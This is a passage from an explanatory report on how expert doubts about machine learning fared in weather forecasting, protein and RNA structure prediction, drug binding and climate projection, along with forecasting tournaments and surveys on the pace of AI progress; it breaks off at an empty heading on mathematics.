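1. An encoder turns observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a global map of the present weather.
2. A processor moves that map forward one day at a time.
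3. A decoder converts the results into forecasts for particular weather stations.

Aardvark works on a coarse grid, with points about 170 kilometres apart at the equator, and uses only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. In tests on data from 2018, Allen and colleagues found that it matched or beat the American GFS at most forecast ranges, except on geopotential at 500 hPa (Z500). It came close to ECMWF's best single forecast on most variables. Its errors were relatively large at higher altitudes and at short ranges, possibly because its observations were concentrated near the ground.

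Aardvark makes forecasts without a physical model, but its training relied on one. Records from many instruments are short, so Allen and colleagues first trained the encoder and processor on ERA5, a reanalysis produced with a physical model. They also scored the global forecasts against ERA5.

ECMWF has tried to remove that dependence too. Its GraphDOP network learns from observations alone and uses no reanalysis or equations of motion. It takes in twelve hours of readings, converts them into an internal description of the atmosphere, and predicts what instruments will measure over the next twelve hours. It then feeds those predictions back in to forecast further ahead.

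ECMWF (2025) estimated in June 2025 that the upper-air forecasts were still one to two days behind those of its established systems. By the following winter, the gap had narrowed at short range. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP and IFS forecasts for June 2022 against balloon, aircraft and surface measurements. The table shows the results for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

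| Quantity | GraphDOP against the IFS |
|---|---|
| Upper-air temperature, wind and Z500 | About level for 24 to 36 hours, then behind, especially on Z500 and high-altitude wind |
| Temperature near the ground | Initial error of 1.8 °C against 2.4 °C; ahead until about day 4 |
| Wind near the ground | Ahead to day 10 |

This comparison favours GraphDOP. It covers one summer month, and winter forecasts had larger errors. Boucher and colleagues scored the IFS on GraphDOP's coarser grids rather than at its full nine-kilometre detail. They also trained the network to minimise squared error, which rewards smooth forecasts. The near-ground results are partly due to GraphDOP learning to predict thermometer readings, whereas a physical model calculates an average for a whole grid box.

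Since then ECMWF has built a prototype that runs every day on live data. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it processes the latest 30 hours of observations and produces a forecast within minutes of the newest arriving. Live data can be late, missing or faulty, so this is a harder test than running on a prepared archive. The prototype still uses data from only some of the available instruments.

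Papers on two other systems report stronger results on parts of the problem. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a global system that makes its own analysis and ten-day forecasts, and beats ECMWF's high-resolution forecast on 91% of the measures tested. It learned from observations and reanalysis, so physics again entered through the training data. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's ObsCast beat operational forecasts of near-surface weather over the United States and Europe, but only up to 18 hours ahead. According to the same paper, end-to-end systems built on observations still lag well behind conventional ones.

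A more modest approach keeps conventional data assimilation and replaces only its physical forecast model with a learned one. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) reports mixed results so far. Assimilation needs a model that reproduces how small errors grow and how errors in different places are related. Learned models miss much of the fastest error growth, which may matter more for assimilation than it did for forecasting.

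Systems that rely only on observations would still face difficulties even if their scores caught up. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that they could suffer when a satellite fails or an agency recalibrates an instrument. Conventional assimilation also checks the quality of observations and corrects their biases. ECMWF thinks a fully learned forecasting chain is likely eventually, but says it does not yet know whether today's systems are just short of a breakthrough, as Keisler's model was in early 2022, or whether learned methods will fail to surpass physics-based assimilation.

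### Weather outside the record

The doubt about unprecedented weather remains the strongest. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. Learned models were competitive with physical models on extremes that had occurred in the training years. They were usually better at predicting temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physical models were usually better at predicting the strength of events.

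Only a handful of the studies looked at record-breaking events. In the largest, Zhang and colleagues identified every place on the grid where the weather of 2018 or 2020 broke a record from the training period. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Across all cases, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, FuXi, mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which comes from a physical model. But on the records, the physical model was better at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the amount by which the old record was broken.

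The counts are less impressive than they look because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points. The three learned models also each produce a single forecast rather than an ensemble, and were designed to minimise average error, which discourages predictions of extreme values. Messori and colleagues found almost no independent tests of newer ensemble models on record-breaking events, and said they would not be surprised by further gains.

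Some local records are also easier to predict than they seem. In 2024 Dubai had about twice the region's highest rainfall in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms from other regions in the training data. In an earlier experiment, they removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from FourCastNet's training data, and the network then predicted the most powerful ones poorly.

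Machine learning models had mixed results on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Weather Bench* that AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than ECMWF's physical forecast at every range, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not. None of the learned models beat the physical forecast on night-time temperatures, which matter for health because people need to cool down. AIFS may also have had an advantage because its training data may have included the heatwave. ECMWF trains the ensemble version on ERA5 data up to 2022, and may have done the same for the version in this test.

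Machine learning models can underestimate the strength of cyclones, but better training data seems able to reduce this problem. ECMWF acknowledges that its model, AIFS, significantly underestimates cyclone strength. But Google trained its cyclone model on records of observed storms as well as on analyses, and Rasp and colleagues call it the best operational system for the 2025 hurricane season.

Forecasters can also combine physical and machine-learning models. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) steers the broad weather pattern in the IFS towards an AIFS forecast and uses the physical model to compute the detail. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the July 2023 floods in North China in which a regional physical model gave useful warnings of 400 millimetres of rain 8.5 days ahead when driven by Pangu-Weather, compared with 3 days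 when driven by the American global model.

### AlphaFold in the laboratory

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold2's predictions in July 2021. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, about a thousand times the number in the Protein Data Bank. When Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Nobel organisation reported that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2.

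The database is less complete than its size suggests. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found that AlphaFold2 predicted positions with confidence for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, and with very high confidence for 36%. Decades of experiments had covered only 17%. Many of the amino acids without a confident prediction are in stretches of chain with no fixed shape, so a better program would not necessarily find one.

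Experimental work has continued. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold2 may not account for the whole difference, since more productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner, but nothing in the finding suggests that prediction has made experiments redundant.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They compared predictions directly with X-ray measurements. Backbones typically differed by 1.0 Å between a prediction and the deposited structure, compared with 0.6 Å between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Many predictions fitted the measurements very closely, but some did not, even in regions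 where AlphaFold2's confidence scores were high. This supports Stephen Curry's complaint in 2020 that the predictions were not accurate enough for detailed chemistry.

### Proteins that move, mutate or join together

AlphaFold2 normally gives one shape for each sequence, but some proteins need two or more to function. Chakravarty and Porter (2022), in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, tested it on 98 proteins that switch between two different folds. In 94% of cases, its prediction matched one of the known shapes but not the other. Its confidence scores were often moderate or high for the parts that change, so a user would have had little warning that a shape was missing.

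Single mutations are difficult for a related reason. AlphaFold2 relies heavily on evidence from related proteins, and changing one amino acid in the target hardly alters that evidence. Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function*, found little or no correlation between changes in the program's confidence and measured changes in stability. However, McBride, Polev and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects*, found that small local distortions in the predicted structures tracked differences between experimental ones. AlphaFold2 may therefore capture some of a mutation's effect on shape without showing whether the protein will still be stable.

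Newer networks are making progress on protein motion. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes BioEmu, a network that generates thousands of plausible shapes for a protein in an hour on one graphics processor. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion. Physical simulation therefore still supplies training examples, much as ECMWF's physical model does for weather.

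*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025), by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, reports that entrants in the 2024 CASP contest did not miss the overall fold of any target unit. Errors remained in areas such as irregular stretches of chain and shapes that change when a protein binds to a partner.

Complexes of several proteins were harder to predict. The main accuracy score for the contacts between proteins almost doubled in the 2022 contest. But *Assessment of protein complex predictions in CASP16* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the complexes in the 2024 contest were still very difficult, and that a typical group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard. They evolve within one person's immune system, so the sequences of related species are of little help in predicting where an antibody will attach. One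 group nevertheless succeeded on over 60% of the antibody complexes, mainly without AlphaFold, so this weakness may not last.

### How much of each doubt is left

Practical use has shown that learned weather models can compete with the best physics-based forecasts. Palmer was wrong that AI would never compete seriously at 7 to 10 days, and Dueben's own employer now expects learned models to become the default tool. Palmer's other prediction, that AI was extremely unlikely to replace numerical weather prediction altogether, has held so far. Schultz and colleagues' harder goal has been partly met. Complete learned systems exist and some score very well, but those with the strongest global results were trained on physics-based reanalysis. The doubt about events beyond the training record remains for the most thoroughly tested models.

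Predicting the shape of an ordinary single protein chain did not take the several more years that some experts expected, nor did it require the physical simulation they thought necessary. CASP's 2024 results make this hard to dispute. Doubts about fine chemical detail have weakened but remain. It is still difficult to predict how proteins move, respond to mutations and form some complexes, and AlphaFold2's success did not explain the process by which a chain folds.

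## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI progress

The doubts described so far come from a small number of people, and later writers often quote them because they turned out to be wrong. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction held each view before the breakthroughs, so it is unclear what experts in general believed. However, researchers have collected dated forecasts about AI progress in general and compared some of them with what happened. Specialists and skilled generalists both tended to underestimate how much AI test scores would improve.

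### Weather workshops that took no vote

In September 2019 more than 100 scientists met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss machine learning for weather and climate models. In *Will machine learning replace conventional weather prediction models?*, Dueben (2019) wrote that participants could not agree on whether a learned model would ever beat a conventional one. Opinions ranged from "certainly-yes" to "I-will-bet-my-house-against-it", but he did not record how many people held either extreme view. He said he didn't know the answer himself. Palmer, who helped organise the workshop, published his much firmer doubts nine months later.

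Almost 400 researchers joined an online workshop that ECMWF and the European Space Agency held from 5 to 8 October 2020, partly to build a consensus on how best to use machine learning. Bonavita, Arcucci and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussions in *Machine Learning for Earth System Observation and Prediction*, but did not report a poll. The participants expected fast progress as weather scientists and machine-learning specialists worked together more. Bonavita and colleagues thought the statistical correction of finished forecasts would probably be the first use to mature. They called imitating a whole physical model the "logical next step", but warned of the curse of dimensionality, the steep rise in the data a statistical method may need as the number of variables grows. Palmer's argument about training data reflected a similar worry.

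One working group of about twenty members discussed whether to replace physical models. ECMWF published the group's notes, which include the remark that it was "a bit unclear how much physics we need". The group thought networks might have difficulty representing chaos, but suspected that the error measure used to train them was part of the cause. It also listed a shortage of independent data as an obstacle.

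The group's members included three of Schultz's co-authors, and Dueben and Matthew Chantry, who later co-wrote ECMWF's account of its own misjudgement. The group's notes are therefore not independent of the better-known quotations.

In *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*, a set of slides from the same month, Dueben described three camps. A conservative weather scientist thinks machine learning is a passing wave. A more active one thinks it can be useful only if it takes account of how the atmosphere works. A supercomputing specialist thinks it will sooner or later replace every conventional tool. Dueben gave advice to each camp but did not estimate their sizes.

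The closest thing to a count of expert opinion comes from the third ECMWF–ESA workshop on machine learning, in November 2022, which about 120 people attended in person and some 700 registered for online. Bonavita and Schneider's *ECMWF–ESA Workshop on Machine Learning for Earth Observation and Prediction* reported that "most participants" expected machine learning to enter particular parts of the forecasting process. Others, including Rasp, argued for replacing whole parts of it.

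By then Keisler's model, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather had all appeared. One working group named all three in its notes, in ECMWF's *3rd Workshop on Machine Learning for Earth Observation and Prediction* (2022), and asked, "Will people still buy ECMWF forecast?" Most participants, then, still expected a gradual change after the first strong results were public. They were partly right, since weather services still run physical models beside the learned ones. But the change came faster than even Chantry, a fairly open-minded insider, expected. In an article that Meteorological Technology International reprinted, apparently soon after this workshop, Chantry said only that learned methods might make up a large part of forecasting within a decade. ECMWF had its own learned model in operation little more than two years after the workshop.

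Recollections of the period are already less reliable than these notes. Bonavita (2024), in *Reflections on the 4th ESA-ECMWF Workshop on Machine Learning*, wrote that the shift from supplementing forecasting systems with machine learning to replacing them entirely "was expected", although technology companies had greatly accelerated it. The 2020 report mentions full replacement only as an enticing idea with caveats.

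Even a show of hands at a machine-learning workshop in 2020 would have been hard to interpret, because people who sign up for one are probably more hopeful about machine learning than forecasters who stay away.

### Public odds on protein prediction

For proteins, the record of expert opinion depends heavily on AlQuraishi. He was aware of this problem, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he urged readers to seek out a range of views and named several researchers he called at least as well qualified as himself, including David Baker, Debora Marks and Jinbo Xu. No poll of CASP entrants from before November 2020 seems to exist.

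On the public forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can give a probability for a future event, and the site combines the answers. One question asks whether there will be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031, and 296 forecasters put the odds at 99%. Those odds date from after AlphaFold2. Without the earlier odds, the question can't be used to judge how surprised the public forecasters were.

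A question opened in December 2021 has a usable result, but it concerns the contest after the breakthrough. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) drew 127 forecasters, who gave DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, a 90% chance of winning at CASP in 2022. It did not win, because DeepMind did not enter. An essay on Metaculus had given only 40%. Its writer thought Alphabet would probably win if it took part, but put the chance of its taking part at about 50%. The crowd's mistake is therefore weak evidence of what it thought of AlphaFold.

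### The tournament of 2022

The best test of forecasts tied to specific dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, usually on subjects outside their own profession. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

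By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts with the results. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

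| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median specialist had expected olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists did so less. The size of their lead depends on how one scores it. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1:

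(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters on the olympiad

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for the specialists

Both scores are terrible (lower is better), but the result was almost four times as probable under the specialists' forecast. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four questions gives a factor of about 65 in the specialists' favour. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but rapid improvement in large language models affected all four, so one correct guess about those models would have helped with every question.

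Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the tournament's groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Specialists had no general advantage because they did worse on some subjects other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists' median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In these examples, specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

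Both groups did much better than a sample of educated laypeople. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Rules like these work well in ordinary years, but they miss sudden jumps like AlphaFold2's.

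The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. A forecast by one careful person, such as AlQuraishi or Palmer, lacks the benefit of being combined with others.

### Biologists on virology, and a standing panel

Specialists may know their field's problems well and still misjudge what software can do with them. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study it announced on 1 July 2025. One question was when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the specialists expected this to happen after 2030.

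In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, published results from the test. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their expertise. A further comparison with the institute found that o3 also matched the top teams. The specialists had been wrong by at least five years, despite their knowledge of virology. They were partly mistaken about what AI could already do, since OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, just as the survey was starting.

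The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects forecasts repeatedly to track changes of mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and will run for three years. Experts expect AI to have large effects on work, science and electricity use by 2040, but disagree widely about how fast.

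In June 2026 the panel repeated one of its original questions for the first time. The question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, concerns AI's overall effect on human society by 2040. Comparing the two rounds can show whether opinions changed, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts for many years.

The panel's answers can also be easy to misread. One early question described several speeds of AI progress and asked what share of the panel would later judge that each had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But a panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, would still answer 20% for rapid progress. The institute corrected both the announcement and the report after readers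 objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

A second dispute concerned the panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, which asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to a summary that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but it based its objection on the institute's own full report.

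### Asking AI researchers about their own field

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of people who build AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those contacted replied, 352 in all. The survey included questions about when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and some of the median answers can now be checked.

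| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not reached by then; one of the fastest robots of 2022 folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | About 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
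| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best student scored 90 |

The researchers' forecasts were nearly right for poker, too early for laundry and about 25 years too late for university mathematics. The errors went in both directions, although the largest one here was an underestimate of progress. The surveys had no comparison group of superforecasters, so they cannot show whether working in AI improved the forecasts.

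The more famous answers concern AI that can do everything people do, and they depend heavily on wording. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this an even chance within 45 years. When they asked other researchers about every occupation instead, the forecast was 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should not come much later than the first. Answers also varied by region, with researchers from Asia expecting machines to master every task in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74.

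The forecasts can also change quickly. In a 2022 survey with 738 replies, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by about 2060. In a survey a year later, with 2,778 replies, that date was 2047. The corresponding date for every occupation in the later survey was 2116, so someone could have quoted the same survey to show that AI researchers were cautious or that they were bold.

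### Forecasts that came too early

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and in 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training posts. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

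Hinton's mistake was partly that he based advice about training radiologists on a forecast about accuracy, which did not by itself support it. A program can be better than a radiologist at finding a particular disease on a particular kind of scan without being able to do the rest of the job, which includes talking to patients and colleagues, dealing with unusual cases and taking legal responsibility.

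People made a longer series of premature predictions about driverless cars. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, so Brin's prediction was about three years too early for that city. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. It did not, and Argo AI, the company developing its driving system, closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which also did not happen.

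These people were raising money or selling products, so their dates were promises as well as predictions, and deserve less weight than private survey answers. But Hinton was not selling a radiology program, and he was one of the world's leading experts on neural networks. Anyone who had learned from his case to distrust confident forecasts about AI might reasonably have still distrusted them in 2020.

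### How the choice of questions affects the score

Whether experts look too cautious or too hopeful depends a good deal on the choice of forecasts. The same forecasters look too cautious on the tournament's AI questions and too hopeful on its questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. Test designers also tend to choose problems that current AI does poorly on but might soon manage, because a test is of little use if scores on it never change. Forecasts about such tests are therefore a poor sample of forecasts about technology in general.

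Unfinished questions cause another bias. Suppose experts correctly give each of 100 possible breakthroughs an even chance of happening within ten years. After three years, perhaps 15 have happened. All 15 arrived before their ten-year median, so anyone who looks only at settled cases will conclude that experts are always too pessimistic. The other 85 are still open, and about 50 of them will take longer than ten years. This bias may affect the olympiad, virology and Putnam forecasts, because people noticed them when AI succeeded. It doesn't affect questions about a test score on a fixed date, which are settled whether progress is fast or slow. In the tournament, 134 of the 172 questions were still open when the institute published its results.

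Overall accuracy figures can also mislead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.126 for Metaculus's combined forecasts, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. A reader who later tried to select the same period on the site got 0.092. Another commenter said the site had done worse on AI than on other subjects, a difference that a single average would hide. The tournament's scores also do little to show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because participants who did well on its short-term questions did not hold consistently different views from other participants about the risks of the coming century.

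A high test score can also be weaker evidence of scientific ability than it appears. The olympiad's examiners already know the solutions to its problems, and the virology test requires written answers rather than experiments. A forecaster could badly misjudge AI's scores on either and still be right about how soon AI would make discoveries or run a laboratory. CASP comes much closer to measuring the scientific task itself, because its entrants predict structures that biologists want to know. AlQuraishi's forecast of a CASP score was therefore also a forecast about a large part of the scientific problem, which is less true of forecasts about MATH or MMLU.

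## What the two cases can tell us about other fields

People remember the doubts about weather forecasting and protein structure prediction because the doubters were wrong. Few writers go back to a field where experts said machine learning would not succeed soon and it didn't. These two cases are therefore a biased sample for judging how reliable expert doubt is.

A fairer test needs fields in which somebody stated an expectation before the outcome was known. RNA structure, the binding of drugs to proteins, climate projection and open problems in mathematics all qualify. The first two resemble protein prediction and climate projection resembles weather forecasting, so similar methods were available and the differences in outcome are easier to explain. Mathematics resembles neither, and it has no archive of measurements for AI to learn from. Four fields are too few to give a success rate,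 and they were not chosen blind. RNA was included because its experts named a date. Mathematics was included partly because AI succeeded at it in 2026, and the two original cases have the same selection bias.

### RNA structure

RNA, like protein, is a chain that folds, but it has four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, instead of twenty. Much of a folded RNA consists of double helices held together by Watson–Crick pairs, the same regular pairs as in DNA. Other, less regular pairs help determine how the helices are arranged. A prediction can therefore get the overall shape wrong even if it gets every helix right.

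The clearest doubt with a time frame in the four fields comes from Schneider, Sweeney and colleagues (2023), in *When will RNA get its AlphaFold moment?* They did not believe that "reliable 3D RNA prediction will be available in the 2020s", mainly because of a shortage of data, and they challenged others to prove them wrong.

| | Proteins | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the Protein Data Bank by 2022 | 164,715 | 6,211 |
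| Units in structures with a resolution of 2 Å or better | 41.6 million amino acids | 34,165 nucleotides |
| Families with a curated sequence alignment | 19,632 | 4,108 |
| Average number of sequences in a curated alignment | 23 | 5 |

The RNA data also lack variety. Two kinds of RNA, both part of the cell's machinery for making proteins, account for 87% of the known structures. At about 205 new alignments a year, RNA would need some 70 years to catch up with proteins. Schneider and colleagues called this a vast overestimate because they expected someone to solve the problem well before then. They also named developments that might make their view too pessimistic, such as methods that need less data and wider use of chemical experiments that probe an RNA's shape.

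Schneider and colleagues' argument that there is too little RNA data resembles the argument that forty years of weather records were too few. The weather argument failed because a network can learn from every place on every map. Dividing the data into smaller examples helps less with RNA. Schneider and colleagues had already counted individual nucleotides, and a network trained on thousands of fragments from the same few molecules still has few examples of the junctions where several helices meet, which largely determine the overall shape.

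Blind contests have so far supported the doubts about machine learning for RNA structure prediction. CASP, the protein prediction contest, added RNA in 2022, and the top four RNA teams combined expert modelling with methods other than machine learning. In 2024 the best learned methods were still no better than traditional ones (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Both kinds did badly on RNAs with no related structure to use as a template. For one target, the predicted structure closest to the real one had nearly all the Watson–Crick base pairs but none of the six irregular pairs. The most successful group combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2 that also handles RNA and drug molecules.

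Learned methods look better outside the contests. *Systematic benchmarking of deep-learning methods for tertiary RNA structure prediction* compared seven programs on 66 RNAs and found the learned ones clearly ahead, though some of the structures may have been in their training data. *trRosettaRNA* reports that one learned program had an average error of 8.5 Å on 30 RNAs its developers chose, but 14.8 Å on the natural RNAs in the 2022 contest. The developers suggest that the contest's targets were harder and less familiar. *Has AlphaFold3 achieved success for RNA?* found that AlphaFold 3 beat most of ten other methods, but concluded that it had not yet matched its success with proteins.

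Several groups have since tried to get round the shortage of data. RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, starts from random noise and folds it in stages, guided by a list of which nucleotides pair up. It doesn't need related sequences. 张 (2026) reported in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* that it got 12 of 14 RNAs right in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3, although programs that use related sequences kept an advantage on larger RNAs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (November 2026) described in *An open structure-guided RNA foundation model for generalizable prediction* a network trained on 21 million RNA sequences with computed pairings. It came close to AlphaFold 3 on three benchmarks, though AlphaFold 3's accuracy on RNA is modest.

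Before the 2026 CASP contest, the organisers wrote on its website that learned methods were usually no better than classical ones for RNA, "despite claims" that they had solved the problem. The contest ended with a conference in Rome around the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) lists several first places for a Chinese team, including one among automatic servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. It gives no accuracy figures, and a first place doesn't show that the prediction was good. The doubt expressed in 2023 has so far held for about half the period it covered.

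### Drugs that bind to proteins

Many drugs are small molecules that bind to a pocket on a protein. A program that helps design them should predict the molecule's pose (its position and angle in the pocket) and its affinity (how tightly it binds). In 2018 AlQuraishi was unsure whether protein structure prediction had made any detectable progress towards the accuracy that drug design needs, and after AlphaFold2 he still didn't expect drug design to change soon. In 2024 *AlphaFold two years on* listed the binding of small molecules among AlphaFold's limitations, but presented the list as a plan for future work. Neither source gave a year by which the problem would be solved.

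The data are plentiful for some proteins and almost absent for others. For the 2024 contest, two drug companies supplied CASP with 228 complexes of four proteins that are well-known drug targets, and 189 of the complexes involved the same protein. The assessors ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it beat every entrant, with a median error in the pose of just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything under 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want about 1 Å, and roughly half the predictions met that standard. Within six years, therefore, AlQuraishi's doubt about fine detail no longer fully held.

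However, the archive already contained these proteins and fragments of many of the drug molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar complexes, the ones a chemist with a new target would care about most.

Predictions of affinity were much worse. The assessors used Kendall's τ, which compares the compounds two at a time and checks whether the program ranks each pair correctly:

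τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The result was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave entrants the experimental structures, and the rankings did not improve. Better pose prediction may therefore do little to improve affinity prediction. With protein chains, by contrast, one program got both the overall shape and the fine detail right.

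Kryshtafovych and colleagues also saw strong grounds to expect further progress in the field soon, some of it by the 2026 contest, partly because more training data were on the way. The OpenBind project aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them within five years. If a lack of data is the main obstacle, accuracy on unfamiliar proteins should rise as these structures become available. In 2026 CASP still listed drug binding among the areas where deep learning "has yet to deliver".

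### The climate decades ahead

A climate projection estimates averages and extremes over many years, under an assumption about greenhouse gas emissions, rather than the weather on a given day. Dueben and Bauer warned in 2018 that learned models would find it difficult to compete, for climate as well as weather. In its 2021 roadmap, ECMWF expected machine learning to be part of climate services by 2031, a much weaker claim than that it would replace the physical models.

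Learned climate models can use the same reanalysis that made the weather models possible, but it contains far fewer examples of climate than of daily weather. Climate scientists usually average over thirty years, so a record that starts in 1940 holds fewer than three separate periods. The planet was also cooler in all of them than it is likely to be in the decades the models have to predict, a problem Dueben and Bauer raised in 2018.

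Scoring is an even bigger problem, because a climate projection for the 2060s can't be checked until around 2070, while a ten-day weather forecast can be checked after ten days. Researchers can leave the most recent decades out of a network's training data and then test it on them, but success would only show that it works for the amount of warming that has already happened. That may not be enough, because the learned weather models of 2022 were more accurate than the physical model on ordinary days but less accurate on most record-breaking ones.

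Simulated weather avoids both problems. A physical climate model can produce as many centuries of data as computing time allows, including centuries much warmer than today, and the ACE network learned from such data. Its builders can test such a network immediately by comparing it with the physical model. But a network trained to copy that model will also copy its mistakes, for example about how clouds respond to warming. Machine learning can therefore greatly reduce the computing needed for climate projections without making them more accurate. As of late 2026, physical models still supply the standard projections, and no test could yet show that a learned model projects the 2060s better.

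### Open problems in mathematics

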